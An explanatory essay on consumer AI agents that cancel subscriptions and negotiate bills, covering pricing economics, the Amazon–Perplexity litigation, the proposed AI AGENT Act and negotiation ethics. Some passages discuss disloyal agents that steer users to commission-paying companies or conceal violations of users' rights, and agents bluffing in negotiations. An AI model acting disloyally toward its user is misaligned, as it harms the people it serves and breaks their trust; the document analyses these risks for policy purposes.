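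In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2023) used payment card records to estimate how much companies earn from forgotten subscriptions. When a bank replaces a customer's card, the old one stops working, so she has to decide whether she still wants the service. Cancellations jumped when this happened. By comparing these cancellations with those in ordinary months, the economists estimated that inattention raised sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

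When a payment card is replaced, subscribers have to decide whether to keep paying for a service. An agent that reads bank statements could prompt that decision every month. If all subscribers had one and prices stayed the same, revenue would fall by about 12% at the least affected service and by more than two thirds at the most affected.

Hassle has a similar effect. Stanley Wei, who runs Pine, a company whose AI agent deals with bills and refunds, describes setting aside 45 minutes for a call, waiting on hold, repeating the account details twice and hanging up unsure whether anything has changed. Wei is selling a way to avoid such calls, but many people will recognise the experience.

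The Star's *The 'annoyance economy' is more than just annoying* (2026) puts the total cost of such chores at $165 billion a year in lost time and wasted money. Companies don't receive all of that. A company earns nothing directly from the hour a customer spends on hold, but it gains when she gives up.

### The argument from transaction costs

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that the costs of using a market, such as finding out prices and agreeing contracts, help explain why companies exist and what they do for themselves. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI agents could do much of this work at very low cost. Agents would take over chores people already do and take on jobs nobody would otherwise have thought worth the trouble. They can keep trying after repeated failures, hold many negotiations at once and start early. The economists imagine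 an agent that begins haggling in January 2026 over a rental for the summer of 2027.

Shahidi and colleagues think agents perhaps have their best chance of cutting companies' profits where those profits come from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they use their phone. An agent that has read a year of a customer's bills can predict her usage better than she can and pick the cheapest plan for it. If agents did this reliably, companies would have more reason to improve their products and less reason to spend money on marketing.

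The economists also give reasons for caution. Many of their colleagues once expected the internet to push sellers of the same product towards a single low price, but it largely didn't. This may be because comparing prices still took time, and people's time became more valuable as they became more productive. Agents would reduce the time needed, but when products differ, easier searching can raise prices, because a buyer who finds exactly what she wants cares less about a cheaper product that suits her less well.

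Congestion is another problem. According to Shahidi and colleagues, AI has made job applications so easy to write that many employers report receiving several times as many as in earlier years. Each applicant has good reason to send more, but employers then struggle to find the right person.

Something similar could happen to discounts. Suppose internet customers pay $58 a month, and the company gives $10 off to anyone who phones and threatens to leave. The lowest price it would accept is $40, so it earns $18 a month from a customer at full price and $8 with the discount. Suppose also that when phoning takes an hour, 80% of callers really would leave if refused. Refusing them would earn the company an average of $3.60 a month per caller, which is less than $8, so it gives the discount.

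If every customer's agent phones to ask for the discount, but only 30% of the customers would really leave, refusing earns the company $12.60 per caller, so it should stop giving the discount. Giving it is more profitable than refusing only if more than about 56% of callers would otherwise leave. Agents that only ask for discounts could therefore end them, and the first people to use such agents would save more than those who came later. If agents could also switch their users to a rival without any effort from the user, the company would keep offering the discount, because the threat to leave would be real.

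*The Coasean Singularity* is an argument about what agents could do, and leaves their overall effect on welfare as a question for future measurement.

### What agents have saved people so far

Personal agents began doing these chores for large numbers of people in autumn 2026. PYMNTS's *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (2026) reports that they can now find and cancel unused subscriptions, and that they may soon be able to buy a single use of a service. Someone who wants to watch one film then wouldn't need to subscribe for a month and remember to cancel.

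The recorded savings are individual cases, such as Bob Lindsey's $500 a year and the San Francisco coach's $250. The coach told CBS News that her agent also saved her several phone calls and about 40 minutes when it booked an appointment with her electricity company. These are actual results, but we can't tell from a few satisfied users what most people would save.

Pine claims a much broader result, an average saving of $300 to $600 a year across common household bills. It says its agents quote competing offers, ask for the department that handles customers who want to leave, and persist through scripted objections. But Pine profits from the claim and doesn't explain how it calculated the average. Its users may also have unusually high bills, since people most often came to it in 2025 to lower their telecoms and insurance bills.

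Loupia reports a projection that agents could cost companies billions. The arithmetic is plausible, since companies would lose $3 billion a year if 10 million Muse users each saved $300. But that assumes every user lets the agent go through their bills, the agent finds $300 to save, and companies don't change anything in response.

A randomised trial would provide much better evidence. Researchers could offer an agent to half of a group of households, chosen at random, and compare the two halves' bank statements a year later. They should subtract the agent's fee and the cost of anything it cancelled by mistake from any savings. The privacy that users give up is harder to price. NPR points out that getting the most out of an agent means giving more personal information to technology companies with "a mixed record on user data".

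### How companies can respond

Companies' simplest response is to raise the basic price, as sellers did in Huang and Xiao's simulated car rental market when AI assistants began cancelling unwanted add-ons.

Companies can also make their prices harder to compare, as Shahidi and colleagues expect. A complicated tariff may confuse a person, but an agent can do the sums, so companies would need to make their offers differ in ways that an agent can't compare by arithmetic alone. For example, the internet company could bundle its service with a sports channel that no rival has. Comparing the offers would then depend on how much the user cares about the sport, which she may not have told her agent.

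Companies can also design offers to sway agents. Shahidi and colleagues expect advertising and nudges to influence agents much less than people, but they also expect platforms to design pages that influence agents specifically. The audit by Buecheler and colleagues suggests that agents don't automatically resist cues such as a "bestseller" label. If agents reduce the profit a company makes from tired shoppers, the company could recover some of it by using such cues to influence the agents.

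Companies can also make agents use slow channels. A phone-only cancellation rule stopped most of Huang and Xiao's assistants, but that barrier is weaker now that Muse can make calls. A company could respond by insisting on speaking to the account holder, or by sending her a code to read out. Each extra step uses up some of the time the agent was supposed to save her.

Some limits on agents are reasonable, because websites pay for the traffic that agents create. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, has introduced a way for sites to charge automated visitors. A fee of a few cents per visit wouldn't stop an agent that might save its user $60, but it would discourage checking the same price every minute.

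### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon has gone further and tried to keep customers' agents out of its store altogether. In November 2025 it sued Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can find and order products. It sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to use the store. Perplexity had declined to label the assistant's traffic so that Amazon could recognise and block it.

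In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant, Comet, out of Amazon's store while the case continued. According to FindLaw, a legal information site, the judge reasoned that customers had given Comet permission to use their password-protected accounts, but Amazon hadn't.

The appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, lifted that order on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) shows how much the result depended on the way Comet works:

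1. The browser runs on the customer's own computer and loads the Amazon page.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers tell the assistant what to do on the page.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for letting an agent shop in their own accounts, because the same law applies in criminal cases. Judge Milan Smith wrote that blocking Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

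The court refused Amazon's request for a rehearing on 10 September. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint, now relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. Manchon and his co-authors report that the underlying case was still going on in early November.

Perplexity's agent can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now, but the ruling covers only the anti-hacking laws. Amazon can still argue that an agent breaks the terms its customers agreed to. The ruling may also not protect agents that run on their provider's servers so that they can shop while the user's laptop is closed, because the provider's computers might then contact Amazon's directly.

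Amazon also began blocking Muse on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from the agent. Constantin reports that Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

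Perplexity says Amazon wants to block its agent to keep showing people ads, while Amazon says it is worried about a "degraded shopping experience". Both could be true, because an agent can endanger customers by handling passwords carelessly and reduce Amazon's advertising income by skipping sponsored listings. If the agent is blocked, a busy customer has to go back to scrolling past the ads herself.

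A store loses few sales by refusing agents while they place fewer than 1% of online orders. If their share grew, a customer whose agent couldn't enter Amazon might buy her coffee machine elsewhere without noticing, which would give Amazon more reason to make a deal with agent providers. An Amazon spokeswoman has compared agents to food delivery apps, which she says should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Bishop (2026) notes in *Amazon's fight with Meta* that nobody knows yet how payments will work under such deals. If stores paid agent providers for orders, customers would have a new reason to doubt their agents' advice.

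### Who pays for the savings?

Careful customers can bring the price down for everyone when a company has to charge all its customers the same. But many companies charge passive customers more, and then careful customers can push up the price that passive ones pay.

Suppose the internet company charges $65 a month to customers who let their contracts renew and $45 to those who phone to complain. Of every 100 customers, 60 do nothing and 40 phone. The company would accept $40 from each, so it earns an average of $17 per customer above that minimum. Then 30 of the passive customers get agents that phone for them. The average falls to $11, and the company raises both prices by $6 to make up the difference.

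| Customers | Before agents | 30 of the 60 passive customers get agents | All 60 get agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 who always phoned | $45 | $51 | $57 |
| 30 who get agents first | $65 | $51 | $57 |
| 30 who get agents later or never | $65 | $71 | $57 |

*Monthly price at a made-up company that recovers all of its lost revenue and loses no customers.*

The first customers to get agents save $14 a month, and everyone else pays more to make up for it. That includes people who used to phone for a discount themselves, because passive customers had been subsidising that discount. Once everyone has an agent, they all pay $57, the original average price. The company earns as much as before, but customers no longer have to spend time on hold.

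This is the worst case for customers as a group, and it is most likely where competition had already used up the company's extra profit. If rivals spend most of what they earn from passive customers on cheap deals for the others, they all have to raise prices when they lose that revenue. A company with large profits couldn't recover as much, because customers with agents would leave for a cheaper rival. Huang and Xiao's sellers recovered only part of what they lost, but they also charged the higher daily rate to renters who had no assistant and still paid for the unwanted add-on.

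Muse has a free version, so cost won't be the only reason people go without an agent. Some won't trust an agent with money, and others won't want Meta to read their email. In the middle column of the table, such a customer pays $20 a month more than her neighbour. She can still phone and ask for the $51 herself, unless the company has made its phone line harder to use to slow down agents.

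## Which rules would change who benefits?

Galanter doubted that new rights alone would do much for one-shotters. People still had to know about a right, claim it and pay to enforce it, so a rule could change without changing most people's results. This fits the evidence from Detroit, where tenants raised their new defences in only 3% of eviction cases. Galanter expected more from organising one-shotters into groups that had good lawyers and could plan across many cases.

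AI agents weaken part of his argument, because an agent can identify a right and claim it for almost nothing. But some of the new proposals give people rights against their own agent's provider, and a disloyal agent is unlikely to tell its user when those rights have been violated.

### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and trustees have a fiduciary duty to put the interests of the person they act for first. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes that this duty doesn't currently extend to conversational AI. If it did, a provider would have to disclose its conflicts of interest and remove them where possible, according to *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026).

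The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would create a similar duty. It is still before a committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The June draft would forbid an agent from benefiting itself at its user's expense (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The provider couldn't take a rival's $100 commission for moving the customer to a plan that costs her $5 more a month, though the wording seems to allow a commission on a plan that suits her just as well.

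Users couldn't sign the duty away in the terms of service. When setting a fine, the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. The customer won't sue over $60 a year, but if the provider does the same to 50,000 users, together they lose $3 million a year.

Providers that rely on advertising have the most to lose, because the duty would stop agents from using personal data for ads. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, so some people might have to pay for an agent they now get free.

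The draft could also make it harder for an agent to give its users the advantage of a repeat player, because it allows a provider to use personal data only as needed for the service the user asked for. A provider could probably use a list of past prices without names, but it might not be allowed to study one user's conversations to negotiate better for the next user.

Enforcement may be the hardest part. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) supports the bill's aims but points out that an agent's mistake about what its user wants can look just like favouritism. An agent that picks the $55 plan may have wrongly inferred that she wanted faster uploads. The draft would let her see a record of what the agent did, but one record is weak evidence of favouritism. Much as Galanter would have predicted, this right works best when someone can study thousands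 of records together and check whether users keep ending up with the company that pays commission. Goodman also doubts that the FTC is independent enough to enforce the rules, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president can fire the heads of such agencies.

### A right to use an agent

The same bill would let people use any registered agent on a large platform, on the same terms as if they were using the platform themselves. Amazon could no longer ban customers' agents outright, but it could still block fraudulent ones and charge for heavy traffic in proportion to its costs. If it refused an agent on security grounds, it would have to report the refusal to the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem.

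This right would cover less than it seems to. The draft applies only to platforms with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers, which excludes most landlords and employers, as well as the internet company in the example. It also gives an agent no more access than its user has, so an agent can't haggle on a website where customers can't. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill is written for agents that enter through a separate "door" and doesn't address agents that control the user's own browser, as Perplexity's does.

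Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue for a broader right. A website may have good reason to stop a subscriber from lending her login to a friend, who might otherwise pay for an account. Her agent would never have bought its own account, so they think letting it use her login is more like choosing a browser.

Platforms object to the cost of serving agents. Some told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request can create 20 times as much traffic as a person. The researchers reply that most automated traffic still comes from programs collecting training data, which their proposal wouldn't protect. Platforms also complain that agents don't look at ads. The researchers answer that the law already lets people use ad blockers, but this addresses the legal objection better than the financial one, since free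 websites still need money. The researchers suggest that agents could make small payments for what they read.

Goodman compares the proposal to the rules that let Americans keep their phone numbers when they switched carriers, which increased competition. But she adds that the EU has struggled to enforce similar rules on Apple and Meta.

Pattison and colleagues also want agents to identify themselves, so that websites can tell them from malicious bots. Loosemore (2026), in a consultant's briefing called *Know Your Agent*, likewise tells organisations to check who runs an agent and what its user has allowed. This could put users at a disadvantage in a negotiation, because a company that knows it is facing Muse can use what it learned from practising against Muse.

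### Free agents, ratings and matched models

A free baseline agent for everyone would help people who would otherwise have none. Without one, they could be badly off if companies recover lost revenue from them, like the customers in the earlier example who ended up paying $71 a month when their neighbours got agents. The AI AGENT Act wouldn't create a free baseline agent, and its advertising rules would make one harder to fund.

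A government could pay for people's AI agents, as it does for legal aid. At $3 a month per user, an agent for 10 million people would cost taxpayers $360 million a year. The agent wouldn't need commissions, and with so many users it could learn which offers companies accept. Commercial providers would probably object to a subsidised competitor. Some people wouldn't want a government agent to read their email, especially if they were in a dispute with the tax office.

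Ratings would address a different problem, which is that customers can't tell whether their agent bargains well. According to the Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), Anthropic's *Project Swap* compares agents with American stockbrokers, who must pass exams and seek the best available price. It suggests that agents may need similar certification, plus a test of whether they have understood their clients.

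A rating that covered the underlying model could be useful. In *Project Swap*, telling agents to be ruthless improved their results by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching from Anthropic's cheapest model to the much stronger Opus improved them six times as much. But providers could train their agents to do well on the test, and companies could read the ratings too. If agents had to identify themselves, the internet company could offer $50 to the highly rated ones and $58 to the rest.

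A marketplace could instead require both sides to use equally capable models. That would remove the capability gap, but the company would keep its data and experience, and a customer with the better agent would lose her advantage. The marketplace also couldn't easily check the capability of a model the company had tuned privately.

Limiting what agents can do may also help the wrong side. *Position* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2025) describes a hypothetical contract negotiation in which each party chooses an expensive or a cheap model, and one party can add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but also gives that party more bargaining power.

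| | Side without the tool | Side that could use the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool allowed | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Tool banned | 4.62 | 3.85 | 8.47 |

*What each side gains after paying for its agent, when both choose what is best for themselves.*

Banning the tool raises the two sides' combined total, so Madmon and Tennenholtz count it as an improvement. But the side that never had the tool gets the entire gain. If a customer uses the tool to find out what her internet company's rivals charge, the ban benefits the company and leaves her slightly worse off.

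### Neutral mediators and equal budgets

A neutral AI mediator could receive both sides' limits in confidence and suggest the midpoint, which is $50 in the renewal. The company would then gain nothing from being more patient or having a reputation for refusing discounts.

But both sides have a reason to lie to the mediator, as they would to a shared agent provider. If the customer falsely gives her limit as $50, the suggested price falls to $45. If the company also falsely gives its limit as $52, no price fits both stated limits, so the mediator finds no possible deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof applies even to neutral mediators.

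If the internet company could choose the mediator for its 100,000 renewals a year, mediators would have the same reason to please it that arbitrators have to please brokerage firms. Assigning mediators at random would remove much of that incentive, though the company would still know more than a customer would about how each one tends to decide.

*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) suggests giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as faster processing or specialised tools. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing up an island by auction, each starting with equal money. If nobody could buy more of the virtual currency with real money, rich users couldn't use their wealth to outbid everyone else for these resources.

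It is less clear how much currency an organisation should get. Suppose an insurer and its claimants bid for faster handling of their disputes, and each side gets 100 credits per dispute. An insurer with 1,000 disputes then has 100,000 credits. If it bids 90 in each of 999 disputes, it still has about 10,000 for the one that matters most to it, where the claimant has only 100. Giving the insurer 100 credits in total would prevent this, but might leave it unable to handle its other claims on time. Equal budgets also wouldn't correct for unequal outside options, since a tenant who must move by Friday can't bid for more time.

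### Does a deal made by an agent count?

In the United States, a contract made by AI agents generally binds the people or companies they act for. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be refused legal effect just because software formed it, provided that the law attributes the software's action to the person it would bind. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms.

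The state law also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with a company's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. This rule covers a person's own errors, but probably not those of their AI agent. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of someone who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The AI AGENT Act doesn't settle whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should bear the loss.

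The EU's E-Commerce Directive requires member states to let people make contracts electronically, but whether an agent's mistake binds its user depends on national contract law. The UK has no special statute for this either, so a court would apply ordinary contract law.

### Protections that don't depend on bargaining

Some consumer laws protect people no matter how badly their agents bargain. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it causes a significant imbalance to her disadvantage, contrary to good faith. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar test. Neither law usually lets a court decide whether a clearly stated price is too high.

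Agents could accidentally weaken the EU protection, because the directive covers only terms that the two sides didn't negotiate individually. If the customer's agent gets a cancellation fee cut from $200 to $150, the company might argue that the fee was negotiated and the test no longer applies. The company would have to prove this, and some EU countries protect negotiated terms as well. The British test also covers negotiated terms, so a customer there would keep the protection even if her agent haggled.

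Cooling-off periods give consumers time to undo an agent's mistakes. EU and UK consumers can usually cancel an online contract within 14 days without giving a reason. An agent could keep looking for a better deal during those two weeks and cancel if it found one. If every agent did this, sellers would face more cancellations and might raise prices to cover the cost. In the United States, the FTC's Cooling-Off Rule gives buyers three business days, but it covers sales at places such as the buyer's home, not online purchases.

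Price rules can protect people who never bargain. Since 2022, Britain has barred home and motor insurers from charging a renewing customer more than they would charge the same person as a new customer. If the internet company had to replace its $65 and $45 prices with a single price, it would need to charge $57 to bring in the same revenue, which is also what it charged once everyone had an agent. The passive customers would save $8 a month and those who used to complain would pay $12 more, so people who bargain well, or whose agents do, have reason to object.

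Galanter doubted that changing the rules would, by itself, do much for people who rarely use the legal system. Laws against unfair terms and laws that let customers cancel within a set period come closest to being exceptions, because the customer doesn't have to win an argument with the company first. Someone still has to enforce these laws when a company ignores them. An AI agent can help by spotting an unfair term or cancelling before the deadline.

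### Should an agent be fair to the other side?

AI companies are also writing their own rules. In October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how lawyers push for their clients while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. According to Colliander's account of the story, Anthropic is considering how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, and how to make it wary of other agents but not "paranoid". It has also looked at having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. Anthropic declined to comment.

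Serving a user fully can conflict with treating the other side fairly. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that an agent is disloyal if it denies its user a benefit because of its developer's own idea of harmlessness. On this view, an agent should be loyal to its user unless that would mean breaking the law. If the law allows the customer to pay $42, her agent shouldn't settle for $50 just because it thinks an even split is fairer.

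The American Bar Association's model rules for human lawyers offer a middle position. They forbid lying to the other side about important facts but usually allow bluffing about the price a client would accept. By that standard, the customer's agent could claim that she won't pay more than $50 when she would pay $60, but it couldn't invent a rival's offer of $45.

A norm against lying is much easier to follow than a norm of fairness. To split the surplus evenly, an agent would have to know both sides' limits, and the company has no reason to reveal its own. Fairness required little sacrifice in *Project Swap*, but it is easy to be fair in a book swap among colleagues.

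If both agents in the renewal aimed for an even split, the customer would pay about $50 instead of the $58.35 that an impatient customer would pay in theory. If only her agent did, the company could exploit it by claiming that $57 was its lowest price. Anthropic can set norms for Claude, but the company selling the renewal can choose another provider's model or tune its own. With a signed mandate, the customer could at least find out how hard her agent will bargain before she relies on the agent.
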